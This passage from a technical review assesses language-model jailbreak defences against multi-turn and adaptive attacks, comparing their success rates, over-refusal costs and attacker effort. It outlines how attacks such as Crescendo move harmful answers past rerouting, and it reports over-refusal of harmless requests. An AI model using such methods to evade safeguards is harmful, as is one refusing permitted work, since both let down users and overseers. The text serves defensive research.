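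Li and colleagues published the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. They removed the models' answers and many requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Replaying the dataset against a new model gives at best a lower bound on its vulnerability, because the attackers were responding to a different model's answers.

### What the attack times show

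Rerouting had the lowest human ASR, but successful attacks against it took less time on average than those against LAT or Cygnet. These results are consistent because Li and colleagues averaged only over successful attacks, and no attempt could last longer than 30 minutes.

Mean time to success counts only the requests that an attacker breaks within the time limit, so a stronger defence can have a lower mean if only the quickest attacks still succeed. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes. If half the requests to one model take 10 minutes to break and the other half would take two hours, its mean is 10 minutes. If every request to a second model takes 20 minutes to break, its mean is 20 minutes, even though attacks on it succeed twice as often.

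A rough correction charges the time lost on failures to the successes. If each unbroken request cost one full attempt, then with mean time $\bar{t}$ and attack success rate $a$, the time spent per success is

$$\bar{t} + 30 \cdot \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

This gives about 42 minutes for rerouting, 29 for Cygnet, 27 for LAT and 17 for DeRTa, which is the same ranking as by success rate. The assumption is crude, since some people may have given up early and some requests had a second attempt.

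Differences between the red teamers make both the times and the success rates less reliable for comparing defences. At least six people attacked each defence, but the group changed, and some carried tactics from one model to the next, so defences tested later may have faced better-prepared attackers. One red teamer had already finished with Cygnet when they found a method that worked well on LAT, so they never tried it on Cygnet. The 30-minute limit also makes the defences look more robust, because a real attacker usually wants one answer rather than 240 and can spend days on it.

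### How a conversation changes the representation

Several red teamers thought that the rerouted model reacted to particular terms in its own answers. When it reacted, its output turned to gibberish and they had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Otherwise, it could go on to produce harmful material. An analysis of the activations may explain why the model sometimes doesn't react.

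A token's activations depend on everything before it, so the same sentence has different activations after different conversations. Rerouting leaves ordinary conversation unchanged, so the model may give a harmful answer if a long, innocent-looking exchange moves that answer's activations close to those of ordinary conversation.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this shift in Llama-3-8B and its rerouted version. They used Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one by referring to the model's earlier answers. An attacking model ran 20 conversations of up to ten turns for each of ten harmful aims. The attack succeeded 64.2 percent of the time against the original model and 54.2 percent against the rerouted one. Rerouting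 therefore prevented about a sixth of the successes, compared with 90 percent in Zou and colleagues' tests on the same model.

The effect varied widely with the attacker's goal. The rate fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent for instructions for an incendiary weapon, but rose from 52.9 to 62.5 percent for converting a firearm. None of these figures is possible with exactly 20 runs, so some runs must not have been counted. Because the automated scorer was also unreliable, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five attacks by hand to analyze the activations.

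They first trained a small neural network to classify answer tokens as coming from harmful or harmless single-turn examples. They trained it on the activations of every answer token in 2,400 examples of each kind from the rerouting datasets. The classifier was right on 99.7 percent of test tokens for the original model and 99.9 percent for the rerouted one.

Then they took the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations and, without changing its wording, fed it to the model with only the last exchange as context, then with the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the answer's tokens that the classifier labelled harmful. In both models this share tended to fall as the context grew longer, usually with a sharp drop when the second exchange was added. With the full conversation as context, the answers looked more benign than harmful.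 The firearm conversation didn't show the sharp drop, perhaps because such content was unlike the harmful examples.

Three further tests narrowed down the cause:

- Putting the entire conversation into a single user message made almost no difference. The effect therefore comes from the content of the context and doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier answers as its own.
- Preventing the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others.
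- Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request raised the share considerably every time.

This is a problem for the claim that all attacks pass through the same harmful internal states. The words of the answer were identical in every condition, but their activations moved from one region to another after enough context. An earlier finding, that rerouting protects less well against kinds of harm unlike the training examples, also suggested that harmful states vary, but here they varied even for the same harm.

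The evidence is weaker than the classifier's accuracy suggests. All five conversations had succeeded against the rerouted model, so the circuit breaker couldn't have fired in any of them. Comparing them with failed conversations would show whether the shift distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. The data also appears to have been split into training and test sets by token, which would put parts of the same answer in both. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may detect some difference between the datasets other than harm, and that other multi-turn attacks may work differently.

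### Adding multi-turn data to rerouting

If conversations move harmful answers into a region that rerouting was not trained to disrupt, a developer can add examples from conversations to the training data, or change the loss to better place the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did both in *X-Boundary* and measured the effect of each separately.

They trained models in several ways using an existing dataset of 1,680 multi-turn dialogues based on ActorAttack, an automated method that approaches a harmful topic through people and things connected with it. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, and preference training taught it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Rerouting used the original loss, with harmful answers from multi-turn attacks added to its harmful set.

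X-Boundary keeps both parts of the rerouting loss and adds a third. The new part uses pairs of texts: $x^r$, a refusal of a harmful request, and $x^b$, a helpful answer to a harmless request on a sensitive subject, such as the health effects of a drug. With $R_\theta$ for the activations of the model in training and $R$ for those of the original model, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(R_\theta(x^r),\, R(x^b))\big).$$

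Like rerouting's own loss on harmful text, this loss stops pushing activations apart once they are at a right angle. Lu and colleagues use refusals in place of harmful answers because they expect the rest of the training to move most harmful activations towards the refusal region. Pushing that region away from borderline but harmless answers should then leave those answers intact.

The table shows each model's average ASR across three multi-turn attacks (ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo) and its average over-refusal rate across four test sets. Both averages are calculated from Lu and colleagues' results.

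| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Rerouting | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39% / 9% | 9% / 37% | 12% / 27% | 9% / 35% | 9% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% / 8% | 15% / 47% | 25% / 23% | 11% / 31% | 14% / 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% / 12% | 26% / 46% | 31% / 30% | 13% / 46% | 15% / 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% / 5% | 26% / 47% | 44% / 8% | 12% / 48% | 14% / 8% |

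Several of these pairs come close to the matched comparison that the R2D2 experiments lacked. On Mistral and the larger Qwen model, the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and with rerouting refused almost the same share of harmless requests, but the rerouted versions let through about half as many attacks. On the larger Qwen model, preference training and X-Boundary both had an over-refusal rate of 8 percent, but the attack success rate was 44 percent with preference training and 14 percent with X-Boundary. On Llama-3, the model used in most of the original experiments, fine-tuning on text did as well as rerouting on both measures.

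The methods were trained on different data, however. Rerouting and X-Boundary also used Zou and colleagues' single-turn harmful set. The supervised fine-tuning data contained refusals but no harmful answers, and only X-Boundary used the borderline harmless examples. Lu and colleagues' breakdown, which starts with rerouting on single-turn data and adds one component at a time, shows how much such differences can matter.

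| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, single-turn data | 20% / 17% | 35% / 12% | 31% / 24% |
| With multi-turn data | 9% / 35% | 11% / 31% | 13% / 46% |
| With borderline harmless data as well | 9% / 20% | 13% / 19% | 19% / 28% |
| With the separation loss as well | 9% / 15% | 14% / 12% | 15% / 20% |

The multi-turn data produced nearly all of the additional reduction in ASR, cutting it by more than half on every model, but also roughly doubled over-refusal. The borderline examples and the new loss then brought over-refusal back down, but neither lowered the ASR below the level reached with the multi-turn data alone, except by a fraction of a point on Llama-3. On Mistral, the new loss reversed most of the increase in ASR that the borderline examples had caused.

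In one test without the separation loss, adding 500 borderline examples removed almost all the protection against multi-turn attacks. A developer therefore couldn't have replaced the separation loss with more borderline examples, because the loss is what makes the multi-turn data usable.

Some of the improvement came from training and testing on the same attack, since ActorAttack supplied both the training dialogues and one of the three tests. RedQueen and Crescendo are fairer tests, and the protection carried over to them on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the multi-turn data cut RedQueen's success rate from 11.5 to 5.5 percent and Crescendo's from 30 to 12 percent. The Crescendo rates are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests only 50 trials per model.

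It is also unclear whether the "multi-turn data" used to train the rerouted models included the conversations themselves. The main text of *X-Boundary* describes pairs of multi-turn queries and harmful answers, but its appendix pairs those answers with the corresponding single-turn requests. If the appendix is right, the gain came from training on a wider range of harmful answers, not from training on them in the context of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that the context should matter, and training on the same answers with and without their conversations would test this.

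The breakdown doesn't cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and where the results were different. On a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, rerouting reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5 to 77.5 percent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 44.5 percent and X-Boundary to 34 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning models have different representations from ordinary ones and because X-Boundary's loss makes training converge faster. The borderline data could have contributed too. Their over-refusal figures for X-Boundary are harder to trust, because two different reasoning models have the same figures on all four test sets, which looks like a copying error.

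*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) modifies the rerouting approach by training the model's internals with a new loss. In the paper's comparison, a method that acts only on outputs did well against attackers who saw only text but poorly against those with some access to the internals, while the new loss did well against both. A person in a chat window sees only text, and against such attackers adversarial data can make up for more of the difference between training on data and training on internals.

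### Repairs that use only text

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reviews defences that train on multi-turn text, by supervised fine-tuning, preference training or a contest between an attacking and a defending model. It finds that they improve robustness overall but don't identify which turn made the conversation dangerous. They can miss a gradual build-up or respond too broadly, and they usually need a careful mix of harmless data to avoid over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found the same difficulties with rerouting, so these problems don't seem to depend on where the loss applies.

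*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) defends against multi-turn attacks by training the model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation, scores a benign and a hostile interpretation of what the user wants, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. It then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses. The training data contain 4,000 conversations from five multi-turn attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, with assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewards accurate assessments and replies that match them. The loss does not directly constrain the model's activations.

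Text-based training reduced the average attack success rate over seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9 to 14.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and the same recipe reduced it from 77.0 to 13.8 percent on Qwen3-8B. After training, the Llama model fully answered 93.3 percent of borderline harmless prompts, about the same as before. Text-based training can therefore make multi-turn attacks much less successful without the over-refusal that Lu and colleagues saw in their text baselines.

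The training data explain only part of this result. Supervised fine-tuning on the conversations and assessments lowered the ASR on Llama to 29.0 percent, and reinforcement learning then halved it. Two other models fine-tuned on multi-turn attacks, without written assessments, had average ASRs of 44.4 and 37.5 percent. Their training data were different, so we can't tell how much the assessments contributed.

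Five of the seven attacks also supplied TRACE's training conversations. On those five, TRACE's average ASR was about 23 points lower than that of STAIR, a reasoning defence trained on single prompts. On the two attacks that were new to TRACE, its ASR was lower by 4.2 and 0.8 points, and a gap of 0.8 points is one request out of 120. STAIR achieved its rates partly by refusing, and it fully answered only 53 percent of the borderline prompts. TRACE's most reliable advantage on new attacks is that it remains usable while being about as robust as STAIR.

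Miah and colleagues also calculated an attacker's effort per success by dividing the average effort per request, including failed requests, by the ASR. This avoids the problem with Li and colleagues' mean times. TRACE raised the effort per success by a factor of 3 to 122, depending on the attack. The factor of 122 is for an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests, so one more success would have lowered it considerably.

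This protection requires less training code that touches the model's internals, but more computation whenever the model runs. TRACE writes about 250 extra tokens before each reply in an ordinary conversation and about 520 during an attack, while rerouting and X-Boundary add no computation when the model runs. Miah and colleagues didn't include either of those two methods in their comparison, and their undefended model was much easier to attack than Lu and colleagues'. Crescendo succeeded 74.2 percent of the time against Miah and colleagues' model and 34 percent against Lu and colleagues', so we can't tell from the two sets of results which defense is stronger. Neither group had people attack its finished model. Rerouting, LAT and Cygnet had all failed that test after doing well against automated attacks.

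## When the attacker adapts to the defence

The red teamers at Scale AI changed tactics whenever one failed. An automated attack adapts like this only if its designer builds it to. Most of the attacks in the original tests of rerouting and LAT were standard programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

### What makes an evaluation adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change. If the defender then modifies the defence, the evaluation needs a new attack that accounts for the change.

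The same paper recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by whichever attack does best on it. Let $s(a, i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests, the two ways of reporting the result are

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a,i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s(a,i).$$

If two attacks each succeed on half of the requests, with no overlap, the left-hand formula gives 50 percent and the right-hand one gives 100 percent. An attacker who can switch methods succeeds on every request.

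The definition comes from research on image classifiers, in which an attacker slightly alters a picture's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. By 2020 adaptive attacks were the field's standard test for defences, but researchers often carried them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

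Researchers studying image models had programs that needed little compute and broke defences more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues argue that with language models, people are more reliable than programs. GCG, an automated attack, needs about 256,000 queries to find one short string, and skilled people routinely do better. Image researchers also agreed on a limit to how far an attacker could change a picture, and *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that text has no natural equivalent. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), researchers don't agree on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model.

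Because good attacks take a lot of resources, many researchers test their defences on fixed sets of prompts that once worked against older models. A defence can overfit to such a set, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against models that call software tools, show how misleading these tests can be. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but their automated search succeeded in 75 percent of cases. Any defence added to GPT-5 Mini could therefore have recorded no successful attacks on the fixed test without contributing anything. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims, including those for defences that work on representations.

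### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

| How the defence works | Defence | Benchmark | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
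| Adds an optimised prompt | RPO | HarmBench | 98% |
| Trains the model | Circuit breakers | HarmBench | 100% |
| Trains the model | StruQ | Alpaca | Every case tested |
| Trains the model | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | 90% or more |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |
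| Relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know | MELON | AgentDojo | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The detectors' results depend on the model they protect. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the detector, compared with 75 percent with no detector. Protect AI and PIGuard also blocked much legitimate work. With either in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent.

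More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents through prompt injections, and every challenge was beaten by at least one of them. The automated search attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. It succeeded on 69 percent of them, while the participants together succeeded on all 29. This comparison favours people because it pools many participants' attempts but counts only one run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

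### Why circuit breakers fell

Circuit breakers weren't in the competition and faced only the reinforcement-learning attack, which worked through text and succeeded on all the HarmBench requests. The probabilities the model assigned to harmful text partly guided the attack, so the attacker needed more than chat access. Still, the 100 percent success rate is far above the single-digit rates that Zou and colleagues reported for most text attacks on the rerouted Llama-3.

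Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with StruQ and Meta SecAlign as defences trained against existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of weak attacks doesn't generalise. This explanation fits Meta SecAlign, which learned from examples of prompt injection. It doesn't fit the rerouting used in circuit breakers, because the harmful training set contains harmful requests and answers but no attack prompts.

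A modified version of the explanation may still be right. The harmful set is also fixed, and training does not include a search for harmful answers whose activations lie outside the region that rerouting covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found such answers at the end of long conversations. An attacker who gets feedback on every attempt might find single messages that have the same effect. Nasr and colleagues report success rates but not activations, so this remains a hypothesis.

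Nasr and colleagues explicitly warn against comparing their figures across defences, so the 100 percent for circuit breakers and 96 percent for Meta SecAlign are not proof that training on internals is no better than training on data. The two defences address different problems and faced different attacks on different benchmarks. The study also aimed to establish whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break.

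Nasr and colleagues claim that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when an optimiser generates the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack in that loop. The evidence for this comes from image classifiers. They didn't test R2D2 or LAT, which both use this approach. They did break Data Sentinel, whose developers had trained it against an optimised attacker, so the approach doesn't guarantee robustness.

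In HarmBench's tests, R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack in its training loop, much better than it resisted PAIR. This fits the second half of the claim, that robustness is restricted to the attacks covered in training. That restriction matters more for text than for images. A limit on pixel changes defines exactly which attacks an image classifier has trained against. LAT similarly limits the size of its perturbations, but nobody can list the prompts whose effects on the activations stay within that limit.

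### When every defence reaches 100 percent

An ASR of 100 percent means an attacker can break a defence, but doing so may be easy or hard. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that complies at once and another that complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100 percent. The ASR can't rank defences that have all reached 100 percent, as circuit breakers have under embedding attacks. Computer security has long measured the effort an attacker needs, called the work factor. For jailbreaks, this could be the attempts, time, skill or money that each success takes.

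Suppose each attempt on model A has a 2 percent chance of success, each attempt on model B has a 0.2 percent chance, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then $1 - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt, which gives these values.

| Attempts | Model A (2% each) | Model B (0.2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 18.1% |
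| 1,000 | 100.0% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

B is ten times as expensive to break as A. An attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once, which is 50 attempts against A and 500 against B. At ten cents an attempt, a success costs $5 against A and $50 against B. But if one paper gave the attacker 100 attempts at A and another gave 1,000 attempts at B, the two would report almost the same ASR. A third paper that tested both models with 10,000 attempts would find no difference.

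Meta SecAlign is a defended version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the original model is a natural baseline. The defensive training reduced the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' search only from 100 to 96 percent, but it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37. That is about 2.6 times as many queries, although 37 would hardly deter anyone. The medians exclude cases that the search never broke, which matters little at a 96 percent success rate but would matter much more at 50 percent. They come from the prompt-injection tests, so there is no matching figure for circuit breakers.

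The ASR is also unreliable near zero, where the judge's errors can be larger than the difference between two models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied several judges to the same answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3 under GCG. Based on human labels, the success rates were 4.2 percent for Llama-2 and 5.0 percent for Llama-3, which is no real difference. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4 and 1.9 percent, so Llama-3 looked more robust, though this gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, so Llama-3 looked less robust, but most of the extra answers it flagged from Llama-3 were refusals.

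### Attackers who learn

The calculation above assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Differences between requests already violate this assumption. If half the requests have a 4 percent chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average is still 2 percent. But with 100 attempts at each request, only about 49 percent of requests would succeed at least once, compared with the 86.7 percent that the formula gives.

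Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.2 percent chance against model B and learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by a twentieth of its current value. Their chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is more than 99 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for an attacker who learns nothing. An evaluator who extrapolated from the success rate over the first ten attempts would badly overestimate the defence.

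Nasr and colleagues saw both patterns. Their attack on Data Sentinel failed almost completely at first, then had a few partial successes midway through and improved rapidly. Against other defences, its score rose more gradually. Their automated search, by contrast, usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suspect that several fresh starts would have worked better than one long run.

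What an attacker learns on one request also carries over to the next. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of drawing harmful answers with it. If finding a method costs $F$, and each later attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ harmful answers cost about

$$F + \frac{nc}{p}.$$

With $F$ at $1,000 and $c/p$ at $5, the first answer costs $1,005, but 200 answers cost $2,000, or $10 each. If somebody publishes the method, $F$ falls to zero for everyone else. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful queries in a domain, is therefore more informative than the cost of breaking a single request.

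### What it costs to break a model

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. They raise the attacker's computation limit step by step and record the average computation used by the point where the attack has broken half of the requests. This measure can distinguish models with similar attack success rates. Template-based jailbreaks succeeded on 99, 98 and 94 percent of HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but breaking half of the requests took 8.2, 13.4 and 22.8 trillion operations. Part of this increase comes from model size, because each attempt on a larger model takes more computation regardless of how robust the model is.

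Comparisons between models of the same size avoid that problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. When the model had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, PAIR never succeeded on half the requests within ten attempts. Later training made the model easier to attack. PAIR needed 79.9 trillion operations to reach that level after preference training, and 72.4 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

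On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training aimed specifically at safety raised the computation that PAIR needed by 43 percent, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 36 to 67 percent. The study didn't include a rerouted or LAT-trained model, so it doesn't show how much computation either method would add to an attack.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) express the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026, their team at the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four commercial models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

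| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

Timm and colleagues report that costs varied by more than a factor of 100. When experts chose the combinations, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6 to 77 percent on Grok and from 2 to 46 percent on Gemini. A single dollar figure therefore can't describe a model's resistance to every attacker.

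These prices are for attackers who don't adapt. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search against a live model and adjust to its responses, so a persistent attacker might break the two stronger models for less than the estimated lower bounds. The leaderboard also tests each company's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show whether the stronger models' results come from training on internals, training on data or separate classifiers.

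### The same data with two different losses

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, come closest to a comparison on equal terms. They trained five reasoning models with two methods on the same pairs of prompts, then built a separate adaptive attacker for each trained model. Each pair contains a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak $\tilde{x}$ that disguises it, and both methods teach the model to treat the two alike.

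Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on text. The model learns to answer the disguised request with the text that the original model wrote for the plain one, including its chain of thought. Activation consistency training (ACT) ignores the answer. It uses the handful of tokens at the end of both prompts that belong to the chat format and are therefore identical, and it minimises

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(\tilde{x})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell,t] \big\rVert^2.$$

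Here $h[\ell, t]$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. Rerouting pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values. ACT pulls the activations for a disguised request towards those for the plain version, which the original model usually refuses. Both methods used about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour.

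The table gives the ASR for fixed jailbreaks and for an adaptive attacker trained by reinforcement learning separately against each model. The adaptive attacker had up to 40 attempts per request.

| Model | Fixed: original | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: ACT | Adaptive: original | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 0% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
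| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 51% | 2% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% | 14% | 11% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

ACT did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and equally well on the fifth. Since both methods used the same data, the difference comes from the training method. This is direct evidence that training on internals holds up better when the attacker adapts. Testing only with fixed jailbreaks would have hidden part of the difference, because the two methods were almost level on Phi-4 and only three points apart on Gemma in those tests. However, most of BCT's failures against the adaptive attacker on Phi-4 were on 15 requests that the attacker had practised on. On the 85 new requests, the failure rate was 6 percent for BCT and zero for ACT.

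Dividing the 40 attempts by the ASR, as Miah and colleagues do to calculate effort per success, gives a rough estimate of the attempts needed to break each request. On Gemma, this was at most about 70 attempts with BCT and 121 with ACT. On Qwen3-1.7B, it was at most about 111 with BCT and 286 with ACT. A success on these two models therefore took roughly two to three times as many attempts with ACT as with BCT. These estimates are too high because an attacker can stop at the first success, but they leave out the roughly 1,800 attempts used to train each attacker.

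ACT reduced capability more than BCT did. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 5.0 points with ACT and 1.7 points with BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, where the two were equally robust to the adaptive attacker, it fell by 7.9 points with ACT and 2.4 with BCT. BCT might have been more robust if it had been tuned to accept the same loss in accuracy as ACT. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal, so ACT may have gained some of its advantage by refusing more borderline requests.

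The results for prompt injection were less consistent. Adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 59 percent of the time with ACT and 94 percent with BCT, although fixed attacks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time with either method. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed injections and ACT did better against adaptive ones. BCT did better on Phi-4 under adaptive attack, but it also destroyed much of the model's ability to do ordinary tasks. Neither method protected Gemma, where the attacker succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

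ACT may suit reasoning models especially well. The researchers who introduced it had found the two methods roughly equal on models that don't reason, with BCT slightly ahead. Shah and colleagues suggest that BCT makes refusal depend on the chain of thought, whereas ACT determines it before the reasoning starts. To test this, they replaced the defended model's reasoning with a compliant chain of thought from the original model. Every ACT-trained model still refused at least 98 percent of the time, while most BCT-trained models complied with jailbreaks.

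The attacker in these experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model trained only briefly, and may well have been weaker than the one that broke circuit breakers every time. Shah and colleagues also did not test ACT against attackers who can compute gradients from the weights, and they acknowledge such attacks may get past it.

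## Classifiers outside the model and probes inside it

ACT and rerouting both change the protected model. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and monitor it, either with classifiers that read the conversation or with probes that read the activations. The last premise of the case for training on internals is that no method requiring fewer resources gives the same protection. These monitors are the obvious test of that premise because they don't require retraining the model and some already protect commercial products.

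An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

### Classifiers trained from a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The system starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests under each rule and answers them, and another model removes any refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, add known jailbreaks to them, and have a model invent new attacks from descriptions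 of existing techniques. The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on the resulting data and a pool of harmless text.

The method resembles adversarial data training, except that the examples train a separate classifier instead of the protected model. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

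Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row. If an attack has an independent 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer to each question, it gets all ten answers only 0.6 percent of the time. An attack that reliably works on every question is much more dangerous than its ASR on single questions suggests.

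The red-teaming and overhead figures for this system come from different versions. People attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, and no single attack got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai site. A later version with smaller classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this later version cut the success rate of an automated set of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The same summary also reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

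Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the red teamers' prompts. These succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no harmlessness training and 14 percent against the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The rate was low even without harmlessness training, probably because the red teamers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers lost much of their harmful detail. The classifiers still stopped far more of these attacks than the model's harmlessness training did.

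### Reading the prompt and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks that got past the older design because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. The size of the loss varied, so a better attack might avoid most of it.

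Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This required no new training method because their input classifier already worked well when it read the whole conversation. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. It used about 50 percent more computation than the two-classifier system because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

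A cascade reduces this computation. A small first classifier screens every exchange and passes only the ones it flags to a more accurate second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't make the model refuse, so the developer can set the first classifier to flag exchanges on weak evidence.

The savings are easy to estimate. Let the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic be 1. The first classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade cost about a third as much and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so the total was

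$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43.$$

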